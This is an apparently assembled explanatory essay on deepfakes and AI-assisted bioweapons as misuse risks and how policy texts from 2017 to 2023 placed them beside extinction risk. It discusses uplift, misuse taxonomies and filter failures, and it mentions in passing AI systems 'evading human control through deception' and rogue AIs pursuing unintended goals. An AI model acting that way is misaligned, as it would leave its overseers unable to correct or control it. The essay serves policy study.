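# Deepfakes and Bioweapons as AI Misuse Risks, and Their Place Beside Extinction Risk in AI Governance

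## What deepfakes, bioweapons and extinction risk are, and how they differ

Deepfakes and AI-assisted bioweapons are two of the most common examples of AI misuse, meaning the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording, made or altered with AI, that falsely presents a person or event as real. A bioweapon is a disease-causing organism or biological toxin used deliberately to cause harm. Policy documents on AI often list both, often alongside the concern that AI could cause human extinction.

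*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, covers deepfakes, biological weapons and extinction risk in a single chapter. The grouping looks odd because a faked nude photograph hurts one person, while an engineered pandemic could kill millions. Fraud, biological weapons and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII, sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent) come under "malicious use". Extinction comes up some pages later under "loss of control", a hypothetical situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. In the press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the bullet on deepfakes and "nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs, is directly above the one on biological misuse.

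### Deepfakes

People faked photographs long before AI, but a convincing fake took time and skill. Early face-swapping programs reduced both with a neural network called an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short set of numbers that capture the face's features and pose, and its decoder rebuilds a face from those numbers. A decoder trained on pictures of the target can take the numbers from an actor's face and produce the target's face with the actor's expression. Later versions added a second network that learned to tell fakes from real pictures. The two were trained against each other, so the first learned to avoid the flaws the second detected. General image generators now need only some photographs of a person to make a fake. Many of the tools are free or cheap, and according to Bengio and colleagues, a user needs no technical expertise and can stay anonymous.

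The best-known harmful use of deepfakes is making sexual images. The targets are overwhelmingly women and girls, and the people who make the images include abusive partners and, in schools, classmates. Deepfakes are also used for fraud. Scammers clone the voice of an executive or a relative and ask for money, and some executives have authorised transfers of millions. Blackmailers can use a fake image to threaten someone. Other deepfakes are meant to deceive people about politics. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) mentions, among other incidents, a fake video of Ukraine's President Zelenskyy surrendering.

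Policies that rely on labels or detectors would help with some of these uses more than others. A cloned voice or a fake surrender works only if somebody believes it, so a reliable label or detector would remove most of the harm. Labels do little for a real person shown in a fake sexual image, because it can humiliate her even when every viewer knows it is fake.

### Bioweapons and two kinds of AI

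Bioweapons also predate AI, and they differ greatly in how far their harm can spread. A toxin harms the people who come into contact with it, while a contagious organism can also infect people the attacker never came near. Almost all discussion of extreme biological risk concerns contagious organisms.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes two ways AI might increase the risk from bioweapons. First, large language models, the technology behind general chatbots, can gather scattered scientific knowledge, explain it to beginners and help when an experiment goes wrong. In Sandbrink's account, they would mainly let more people do what only a few can do now. Second, biological design tools, which developers train on biological data, can propose new proteins or other biological designs. These tools would mostly help people who already have expertise, and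 would mainly increase the worst harm that the most capable actor could do.

Sandbrink combines chatbots and design tools in a grid. With neither technology, few people can cause large-scale biological harm. With chatbots alone, more people can reach the existing level of harm, and with design tools alone, the same few people could reach a higher one. With both, more people could reach the higher level. In 2023 he called these risks largely speculative and asked for controlled studies of "uplift", meaning how much better a person performs a harmful task with AI than without it. A related term, "marginal risk", means the danger a technology adds beyond what existing tools and defences already allow. Researchers have since run controlled uplift studies, with mixed results.

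The distinction between the two kinds has become less clear since he drew it. Bengio and colleagues report that developers now put chat interfaces on design software, and that general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, can operate specialised tools for users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Most biological AI tools are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify the trained model. Scientists used tools of this kind to speed up work on vaccines and treatments during the COVID-19 pandemic, and any restriction has to take such benefits into account.

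### Misuse, accident and structure

Analysts usually sort AI risks by cause rather than by the size of the harm, which is why a fake nude and a pandemic can fall under the same heading. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) set out the scheme that much later writing follows. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm, and their first example is deepfakes. Accident risk is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road.

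They thought this pair left out a great deal, so they added a third category, structural risk, in which technology changes people's situation in a way that leads to harm even if nobody misuses anything and every machine works as designed. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one contested reading, its interlocking timetables pushed governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation. They suggest asking whether changing one person's behaviour would have much reduced the risk. If not, the cause is probably structural.

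A case can move from one category to another as investigators learn more. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system, which would make the death an accident. But the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, at a time when their unit was under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Deepfakes can also fit more than one category. A boy who uses an AI tool to make a fake nude image of a classmate is misusing the tool, but the business that profits from selling it to him is also part of the explanation.

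The scheme explains the policy list fairly well. Deepfake abuse and a biological attack both need a person who means harm, so both are misuse. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which most AI safety policies treat together, as intentional harm by humans. Extinction through loss of control needs no such person, so Bengio and colleagues list it under malfunctions. They warn that their categories overlap and that including a risk in the chapter does not mean it is likely or severe.

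The scheme has drawn two complaints. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes" and concede that the definition is political, because somebody has to decide what counts as harmful. The second complaint is about negligence. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took its author to hold that much of the extinction risk, perhaps most of it, comes from negligence, which sits between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah answered that "accident" already carries blame in ordinary speech: people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. The dispute is partly about words, but it has some practical importance because a company that releases a dangerous model without proper tests intends no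 harm and is still the obvious party to regulate.

### Catastrophe and extinction

Severity needs its own scale, but the terms for it are defined inconsistently. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but humanity can eventually recover. Chin's threshold is several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order. The review *Extinction of the human species* acknowledges that "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition. Company policies and laws set their own thresholds, some as low as 50 casualties, so "catastrophic" means little without a number. The use of "systemic risk" is even less consistent. In EU law it covers large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, including CBRN risks, whereas Bengio and colleagues use it for broad social effects such as job losses.

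"Existential risk" is a narrower term. Bostrom (2002) introduced it in *Existential Risks* for an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord's book *The Precipice* defines it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Under either definition, a permanent worldwide tyranny could qualify even if nobody died. Ord's later *The Precipice Revisited* lists pandemics, AI, climate change and nuclear weapons as four of the biggest risks. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to, and one open question is whether to measure the loss in potential or in expected value.

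*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) classifies risks by scope and severity, and its scheme covers both deepfakes and bioweapons. Scope runs from a single person through a region and the whole world to all future generations. Severity runs from barely noticeable through endurable to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. A sexual deepfake is personal in scope, and endurable or crushing depending on what it does to the victim's life. A contained biological attack is local in scope and crushing, while a pandemic is global in scope. A risk is existential only if the harm is crushing and reaches all, or almost all, future generations.

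To show how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe with survivors, Bostrom borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between the first two. Parfit thought it was between the last two, because survivors could rebuild and history might continue for another billion years. People who agree with him will treat a pandemic that kills everyone as a different kind of event from one that leaves survivors, while others will probably find the distinction hard to care about. A good deal of the argument over AI priorities stems from this disagreement.

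Most biological attacks would fall far short of extinction. Many would use an agent that does not spread from person to person. To cause extinction, even a contagious disease would have to reach almost everyone, including isolated communities, and leave too few survivors for the population to recover, despite efforts by governments and doctors to stop it. Past pandemics suggest how hard that is. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, and the 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people, or about 3 to 6 per cent of the world's population. Bostrom points out that the 1918 pandemic is barely visible on a graph of world population over the last century.

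A pandemic is nonetheless the usual example of misuse that might approach extinction, because it spreads itself. A deepfake does no more than its makers and sharers make it do, whereas a small group could in principle start an outbreak and then lose all control of it. Natural history is also an imperfect guide to deliberate design. Sandbrink thinks design tools might eventually make possible pathogens worse than anything in nature, some of them bad enough to pose an existential threat, though he calls terrorism of that kind a low-probability scenario: very few people want such a thing, and it would take great skill, time and resources. The worry is older than chatbots. Bostrom's 2002 list of ways humanity might die out, in rough order of probability, had a badly programmed superintelligence in fourth place and a genetically engineered pathogen in fifth. Deepfakes did not yet exist, and they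 came onto the policy lists by another route. (Some researchers do argue that smaller harms could add up to an existential one.)

Nobody has measured how likely the worst case is. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, with about ten percentage points from AI that does not share human aims and about three from engineered pandemics. *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of sceptical essays, disputes the biological figure. Other published estimates of that risk are orders of magnitude lower, and the series finds little credible support even for those. All of these numbers are judgements, and the wide gap between them is a reason not to rely on any of them.

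### The two harms side by side

The table draws mainly on Bengio and colleagues, with the stopping points from Anderljung and Hazell and from Sandbrink.

| | Deepfakes | AI-assisted bioweapons |
|---|---|---|
| How often it happens now | Routinely; reported incidents are rising, but nobody has reliable totals | No confirmed AI-enabled mass-casualty case |
| Worst case | Lasting trauma or a ruined career for one person; a deceived public in a political crisis | A pandemic that kills millions; at the far end, a disputed chance of extinction |
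| Who suffers | Mostly women and girls (sexual images); people and firms that lose money (fraud); voters (political fakes) | Potentially anyone, including people far from the attack |
| Reversibility | Partial: banks may recover money and platforms can delete copies, but images resurface | Deaths are final, and nobody can recall an outbreak |
| Skill and materials | Almost none: a few photographs and a free or cheap tool | Laboratory skill, equipment and regulated materials |
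| Where someone can stop it | Image tools and online platforms; courts afterwards | Frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), design tools, laboratories and DNA suppliers |

The last row matters most for governance. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" in which a person acquires a capability and misuses it, harm follows, and society responds. Intervening late allows a response based on what the person made and what he did with it. This often works for images, since a platform can remove a picture and a court can punish whoever posted it. Early filters are less precise. A filter that blocks violent requests may let through a horse lying in "a puddle of red liquid", while one that blocks sexual words may refuse a request for a swimmer doing breast stroke. Early intervention makes more sense for an app that only undresses people, because banning that capability would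 prevent almost no legitimate use.

For weapons, by contrast, the balance favours prevention, because a response after release comes too late for the people killed. Anderljung and Hazell make this argument about AI-designed chemical toxins, but it also applies to biological weapons. Controls can apply to the AI model or to physical supplies. Sandbrink favours compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, because a design harms nobody until someone turns it into a physical agent. Some suppliers already screen orders voluntarily.

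Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios to decide whether a restriction is justified. The first divides the total harm from misuse (the number of misuses times the average harm of each) by the total benefit from legitimate use, calculated the same way. The second measures how well the restriction targets misuse without limiting legitimate use. A million misuses that each do one unit of harm count the same as a single misuse that does a million. The formula can therefore justify strict controls on deepfakes because there are so many of them, and on biological tools because a single misuse could do so much harm. The evidence for the two cases is very different, since investigators can at least try to count deepfakes, while both the number of attacks and the harm of each are guesses for an AI-assisted pandemic.

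### The law before AI

Existing law already applied to both harms. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, member states may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, whatever tools they use. Anderljung and Hazell write that societies usually handle deliberate harm by finding and punishing offenders afterwards, and they cite the treaty as an exception because it forbids the capability itself.

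Existing laws already applied to some deepfakes. Fraud law covers a cloned voice as it covers a forged letter, and defamation law can cover a fake that damages someone's reputation. Both fit poorly when an image is openly fake, because nobody is deceived. Sexual-offence law addresses the harm of sexual deepfakes more directly, but legislators often wrote it with real recordings in mind. By 2023, several jurisdictions had introduced laws or voluntary frameworks specifically on non-consensual deepfake pornography. These rules are national or, in the United States, often made by individual states, where federal law can override them (preemption).

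## 2017 to 2022: deepfakes and biological misuse as separate worries

The word "deepfake" dates from late 2017, when a Reddit user posted a tool for putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Researchers could already do similar things, and a team at the University of Washington had altered footage of Barack Obama so that he appeared to say things he had never said. But amateurs could use the Reddit tool, and within a few months lawyers, journalists and security experts were writing about the possible consequences. Biologists had by then been arguing for more than forty years about research that could help someone make a weapon, but they hardly discussed AI. The two discussions stayed mostly separate until about 2022, and people who worried about AI misuse in those years wrote much more about faked video than about biology.

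### A survey of AI misuse in 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was one of the first broad surveys of how people might deliberately use AI to do harm. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 for specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Its 26 authors worked at universities, think tanks, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the AI company OpenAI. Two of the OpenAI authors, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic.

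*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argues mainly that AI could reduce the labour an attack requires. A skilled person needs some time to research and write a convincing scam message for one particular victim. If software does that work, more people can run the scam, each of them can run it more often, and victims who were previously too poor to bother with become worth targeting. Sandbrink later made a similar argument about chatbots and biology. *Malicious Use* also predicts some new kinds of attack, such as a swarm of drones that no human team could steer by hand.

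"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) sorts the threats into three domains. Digital security covers hacking and online fraud, including impersonation with a synthetic voice. Physical security is mostly about drones, robots and self-driving cars. Political security covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video, such as a realistic video of a state leader making inflammatory remarks. According to the report, recording and authentication technology still had an advantage over forgery in early 2018. It predicted that this advantage would shrink, after which a video might no longer settle a dispute about what had happened.

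Deepfakes proper appeared while Brundage and colleagues were writing, and got a single paragraph, which does not mention the women in the videos. Reddit and several other sites, some of them pornographic, had begun to remove the videos, and Brundage and colleagues thought this had probably slowed the tool's spread at least a little, mainly among less skilled users. They took the episode as an early sign that people would stop trusting what they see. That is an odd lesson to draw, since they also note that the videos mostly appeared in forums that labelled them as fictitious.

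None of the survey's three domains covers biological weapons, although at least one person at the workshop worked for a biorisk organisation. (Chin's 2025 list of catastrophic AI risks is the reverse, with CBRN included and deepfakes left out.) Biology comes up mainly as a field with useful experience of governing dangerous research. The survey's omission of biological weapons is probably due in part to its scope, which was limited to technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. The survey also rates the largest attacks, such as one on a facility holding weapons of mass destruction, as the least likely, because governments and large companies would be the first to install good defences.

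The four recommendations are general. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take seriously that their work is "dual-use", meaning people can use it for good or harm, and warn those affected when they foresee a harmful application. The field should borrow methods such as "red teaming", in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, from areas with longer experience. More kinds of people should join the discussion.

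AI researchers normally published all their results, often with the code, and others could reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the question of whether some results should go through a risk assessment before publication, as was already normal in biotechnology and computer security. It gave voice cloning as an example of work that might be too risky to publish in full. It also described "central access", in which a company keeps a model on its own machines and lets customers use it under conditions.

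### Harm to individuals and to democracy

*Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2018) was the first long legal analysis of deepfakes. It circulated as a draft for more than a year before appearing in the *California Law Review* in 2019. Chesney and Citron distinguish harm to particular people or organisations from harm to society.

The first kind was already happening. A Reddit forum for fake sex videos of celebrities had gathered more than 100,000 users before it closed. Ordinary women were targets too. One man said he had used about 380 photographs from the social media accounts of someone he knew in high school to make a video of her. Chesney and Citron expected most victims to be women, and later evidence has confirmed this. They discussed the psychological damage to victims and the lasting damage to their job prospects, since employers search for applicants' names and tend to avoid those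 with embarrassing results. Blackmailers could demand money or real nude images in return for not releasing a fake.

They also worried about sabotage, where timing matters a great deal. In 2016 someone released a genuine video of an American football player smoking marijuana just before the draft, when professional teams choose new players. It may have cost him as much as $16 million. A fake could do the same, and proving it false the next morning would not help him because the teams would already have chosen. Elections are vulnerable in the same way. Before the French presidential election of 2017, Russian hackers stole and altered documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. The operation failed partly because they released the material early enough for his team and the press to point out its flaws. A convincing fake recording released as the polls opened would leave no time to expose it.

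The best-known idea in *Deep Fakes* is the "liar's dividend". Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can escape blame by calling it fake. This works even if nobody makes a deepfake. Each public warning about deepfakes, though meant to help, makes the excuse a little more believable. Brundage and colleagues had seen the same possibility, but the name made it memorable.

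Sexual deepfakes already existed, while most of the political cases were hypothetical, such as fake videos of a soldier murdering civilians or a candidate confessing to a crime. The article opens with a political fake that did spread widely. It appeared to show Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, tearing up the US Constitution, but in the original she was tearing up a shooting target. Many people believed the fake despite its poor quality, which suggests that political deception did not depend much on better technology.

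Chesney and Citron were confident that deepfake tools would spread. They took their reasoning from Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum's book *The Future of Violence*. A dangerous technology spreads slowly when it needs something scarce and physical, as a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Deepfakes need only knowledge and data, and many people who have the knowledge want to share it. A *New York Times* reporter had already used a free program to put his own face on the actor Chris Pratt's body. Bioweapons fall somewhere between these cases, because they need laboratory work as well as knowledge.

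The article surveys lawsuits, criminal penalties, regulation and sanctions, and finds no single solution. It also warns that people afraid of fakes might pay a company to record their whole lives so that they always have an alibi, and give up most of their privacy as a result.

### How deepfakes came top of a crime ranking

In August 2020 University College London (UCL) published *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat*. The ranking came from a two-day workshop in February 2019, organised with the university's Dawes Centre for Future Crime. Of the 31 delegates, 14 were academics, ten came from government, defence and the police, and seven came from business. Nearly all worked in Britain. They considered 20 ways AI might help criminals over the next 15 years.

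The delegates judged each crime on four criteria:

- **Harm** to victims or to society.
- **Criminal profit**, which meant success in whatever the criminal wanted, so terror counted as well as money.
- **Achievability**, or how feasible the crime would be.
- **Defeatability**, on which a high score meant that the crime was hard to stop.

Small groups placed the crimes on a grid for each criterion. The grid had only one space at each end and four in the middle, so a group could not call everything extreme. The organisers averaged the results and combined them in one formula:

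severity = the lower of (achievability + defeatability) and (harm + profit)

The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second how bad it would be. The formula takes the lower of the two, so a crime ranks high only if both are high. A crime that scores 4 for impact and 1 for likelihood therefore ranks below one that scores 2 for each, even though the first crime would do more damage.

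Impersonation by fake audio or video ranked first because it scored highly on all four criteria. The delegates imagined a criminal posing as someone's child on a video call to get money from elderly parents, gaining access to a secure system by impersonating someone over the phone, or faking a video of a public figure. They doubted that software could detect fakes in the long run and thought the only defence might be for people to stop trusting what they see, which would itself be a loss. The top group also included driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Crashing financial markets ranked lower, despite high scores for harm and profit, because the delegates thought it very hard to do.

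The ranking also placed crimes higher if they affected many people. AI-assisted stalking came near the bottom, and the organisers explained that although it can be extremely damaging, it affects one person at a time. By that logic, a single sexual deepfake would also have ranked low. Deepfakes came first because of fraud and the loss of public trust, and sexual images were not among the main examples.

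None of the 20 crimes involved biology, which is not surprising given that the academics came from crime science, computer science and public policy. The ranking therefore does not show whether deepfakes are worse than bioweapons. An engineered pandemic might have ranked fairly low even if it had been included, because it would have been hard to achieve in 2019, which would have lowered the first sum. The organisers called the exercise speculative and thought that news about election interference and disinformation had influenced the scores.

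### Dual-use research before AI

Biologists had begun to address the risks of their own research much earlier. In 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California dealt with the new technique of combining DNA from different organisms. As Brundage and colleagues recount, the scientists backed a halt to certain kinds of experiment and started research on containment, while regulation developed alongside it. Leading researchers in the field, including Paul Berg, drove the process.

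A later dispute was about "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make an organism more dangerous to understand a threat better. Supporters argued that it helps the world prepare for outbreaks. Critics feared accidents or misuse of the published results. From 2012 the United States required extra review of federally funded research on certain dangerous organisms and toxins. In October 2014 it paused funding for some gain-of-function work. It lifted the pause in December 2017, around the time the first deepfakes appeared, and introduced a new review process for proposals.

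These rules applied alongside the Biological Weapons Convention and dealt mostly with experiments, funding and publication. That suited a field in which dangerous work needs a laboratory and usually a grant. Few papers were sensitive enough to hold back, so the rules did little to hinder ordinary science. AI had no similar rules. *Hammering with the telescope* notes that dual use was openly recognised in chemistry and the biology of contagious disease, while the use of AI for crime had received little study. It also questions whether top-down restrictions would work for AI, because computing power and data kept getting cheaper.

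### A drug-discovery model and toxicity

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), a paper about chemistry, did the most to connect AI with this older debate. In it, Urbina and colleagues described a test at an American company that uses AI to look for new medicines. A Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had invited them to speak about misuse, which they had not seriously considered before. Their software normally avoided toxic molecules. When they made it seek toxicity instead, it listed tens of thousands of candidates within hours, including a few known chemical weapons.

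The researchers worked only on a computer and made none of the molecules, and predictions of toxicity can be wrong. Using such a list would still require a trained chemist, equipment and ingredients, some of which governments control. The paper is even weaker evidence about pandemics, because chemicals are not contagious. It does show that a useful commercial tool could be used to design toxic molecules with little extra work, and that specialists in the field had not noticed this. Anderljung and Hazell took their example of AI-designed toxins from the paper a year later.

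### General-purpose models in late 2022

Up to this point, the two worries were about different software, such as face-swapping programs for deepfakes and drug-discovery models for biological misuse. Neither could be used for the other purpose, so each developer had one kind of misuse to think about.

General-purpose models ended that separation. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, produced only text, so it could not make a deepfake by itself. But it could write the script for a deepfake or a fraudulent phone call, and it could also answer questions about microbiology. Over the following year, companies added images and speech to their chatbots.

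This gave the people who ran such a model a reason to think about both harms at once. ChatGPT worked much like the "central access" that Brundage and colleagues had described in 2018, in that users sent requests to the company's servers and the company could refuse them. Its usage rules had to cover both sexual fakes and dangerous biology. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator released in August 2022, could not refuse requests once the model was on a user's own computer.

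## 2023: governments and researchers list both beside extinction

Once a single model could help with both faked media and biology, people outside the AI companies also began to discuss the two together. In 2023, campaigners, researchers and governments published texts that discussed one or both alongside human extinction. Some only listed the risks together, while others claimed that one harm could lead to another. US Vice President Kamala Harris argued that a deepfake could itself be "existential" for its victim.

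### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter had more than 27,000 signatures by early May. Signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, which had released Stable Diffusion the year before.

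In a single paragraph, the signatories ask whether people should let machines fill the media with "propaganda and untruth", automate every job, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, or risk losing control of civilisation. They object to leaving any of these decisions to "unelected tech leaders". They do not claim that propaganda leads to loss of control, or that the two are equally bad. They come closest to ranking the dangers when they demand that confidence in a system's safety increase with the size of its possible effects.

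The letter never mentions sexual deepfakes, but it calls for watermarking and for provenance systems, which record where a file came from, so that people can distinguish real media from synthetic. Biology appears only in a footnote, which lists gain-of-function research and human cloning among the things society has paused before. The letter therefore uses biology as a precedent for restraint, not as an example of AI misuse. The precedent is fairly weak because the American pause on gain-of-function research was so limited.

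*Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy brief the institute published three weeks later, connects the harms more closely, as stages in the development of one technology. According to the brief, AI could already produce misinformation and "authentic-looking fakes", and more advanced systems might help non-state groups develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons cheaply. In the worst case, the systems would pursue their own goals with no regard for human existence. As evidence for this last stage, the brief cites a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI experts, in which nearly half of those who answered put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more.

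The case for a pause is that, if the harms are stages, stopping the technology early prevents the later ones. This argument works less well for fakes, because a halt on models more powerful than GPT-4 would not have removed Stable Diffusion from computers that already had it. The brief recommends standards for identifying AI-generated content and, as a separate remedy for weapons, independent audits before release, including checks on whether biomedical systems could create new pathogens.

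### Twenty-two words on extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which is one sentence of 22 words. It asks the world to make preventing extinction from AI a global priority, as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other "societal-scale risks". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but nobody from Meta's leadership did. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, also signed.

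The statement does not mention deepfakes or disinformation. It includes pandemics only as a comparison, a danger that governments already took seriously after COVID-19, and does not claim that AI would cause one. It also does not say how likely extinction is. The signatories ask for the kind of priority that pandemics and nuclear war receive, and a person could sign while thinking AI much less likely than either to kill everyone. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

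The statement was short because the signatories did not agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the *New York Times*, in remarks reprinted by the Columbia Journalism Review, that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message". The brevity probably helped him collect signatures, but it left journalists to ask how AI would cause extinction. The statement mentions no AI-made weapon, but in an emailed answer reported in CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics*, Hendrycks's first example was people using AI to design bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. His second was people deliberately releasing a hostile AI.

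He was less consistent about how to classify misuse. In the press release he listed "malicious use" and misinformation among the immediate risks, and contrasted them with the threat that future AI might pose to human existence. Yet a bioweapon attack is malicious use, and it was his leading example of a societal-scale risk. Misuse therefore belongs with both present harms and extinction risks. Critics soon charged that talk of extinction distracted from present harms, though the Center had already written that addressing those harms was crucial.

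### Bioterrorism and persuasion in one category

Three weeks after the statement, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety published a longer explanation, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They sort catastrophic risks by cause, much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe did in 2019, but with four causes instead of three. Malicious use is intentional. An "AI race", in which companies or countries cut corners to keep up with rivals, is structural. Organisational failures are accidental. "Rogue AIs", systems that pursue goals their makers never intended, are internal to the technology.

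Malicious use includes both bioterrorism and "persuasive AIs", along with the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by governments or companies to entrench their power. The chapter begins with the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to bring about the end of the world and killed 13 people in a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example shows that some groups want mass death, but it is also evidence of how difficult such attacks are, because Aum had money, members and time and did not kill more.

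On bioterrorism, they argue that AI could lead to worse weapons and enable more people to make them, the two effects Sandbrink described the same year. They treat the chance of an engineered pandemic as roughly proportional to the number of people who have the skill and the access to technology to cause one. They cite an estimate that about 30,000 people already have both. If AI assistants multiplied that number by a hundred, the risk would increase about a hundredfold.

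This holds only if the additional people are as likely to want a pandemic as the existing ones, and if an assistant's explanations can replace years of laboratory practice. The additional people might even be more likely to want one, since trained scientists have careers to lose. Whether explanations could replace practice was an open question in 2023. Hendrycks and colleagues make a stronger argument about speed. One variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the US population within 100 days of its detection, and a defence that takes longer than that to organise will come too late for many people. They conclude that engineered pandemics could be an existential threat, though their illustrative story ends with millions of deaths rather than extinction.

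The argument about persuasion is that software could write disinformation tailored to each reader, for millions of people at once. People who had come to trust a chatbot as a friend might believe what it told them. Only a few organisations can build the best systems, so they might also come to control what counts as reliable information. Eventually, people might share too few facts to cooperate, or even to debate existential risks sensibly.

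Hendrycks and colleagues discuss persuasive messages in their section on persuasion, but not sexual images or cloned voices, the kinds of deepfake most victims encounter. Both would fit easily in a category named after malicious use of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues left them out because they were listing catastrophes, and harm to one person does not count as a catastrophe even when it ruins that person's life.

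Some of their remedies apply across the category. They want developers of general-purpose models to be legally liable for the harm their systems do, and they want monitoring that can detect misuse, such as new disinformation campaigns. They also want companies to keep dangerous capabilities on their own servers, check who their customers are, and show that a model poses minimal risk before releasing it openly. For biology, they add controls on specialised models, the removal of biological data from the training of general-purpose ones, and public-health measures such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases. They warn that governments could overreact to these risks with mass surveillance and create a permanent tyranny, which they also count as an existential risk.

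Near the end they argue that present harms, catastrophes and existential risks are "deeply intertwined", so it makes little practical sense to work on extinction alone. No other text that year made as strong a claim about how these harms relate. In one example, AI manipulation weakens democracy, which can lead to a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. In another, a company racing its competitors neglects security, its model is stolen, and the model reaches someone with bad intentions. They add that a society that tolerates smaller harms gets used to them and may "drift into danger".

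Each step in these chains is plausible, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not estimate the probability of any of them, and a chain of several uncertain steps can be quite unlikely as a whole. The chains also link some deepfakes to extinction much more strongly than others. A fake that swings an election might contribute to the collapse of a democracy, but the only route they describe from a fake nude of a teenager to extinction is as one more harm that people learn to live with. Someone who cared about present harms only because of their link to extinction would therefore have little reason to care about the teenager.

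### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the *Federal Register* as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies and cannot create new law. Most of this one directed agencies to write reports, standards and guidance. Its record in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, describes it as applying mainly to government.

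The order covers biology and faked media together. The first of its eight principles, that AI must be safe and secure, mentions security risks in biotechnology and ends with a promise of labels that tell Americans which content AI has generated. After that the two go separate ways. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. It gives three examples:

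- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks;
- evading human control through deception.

The same definition thus covers both biological weapons and loss of control, but not faked media. It never mentions extinction; its third example comes closest to doing so.

The reporting duty was the main part of the order that applied to private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents make demands of industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing such a model or intending to. A company had to report its training plans, who held the trained model, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. Until the government had written testing guidance, those results had to include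 any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain. The order required only disclosure, so a company could still release a model that did badly in the tests.

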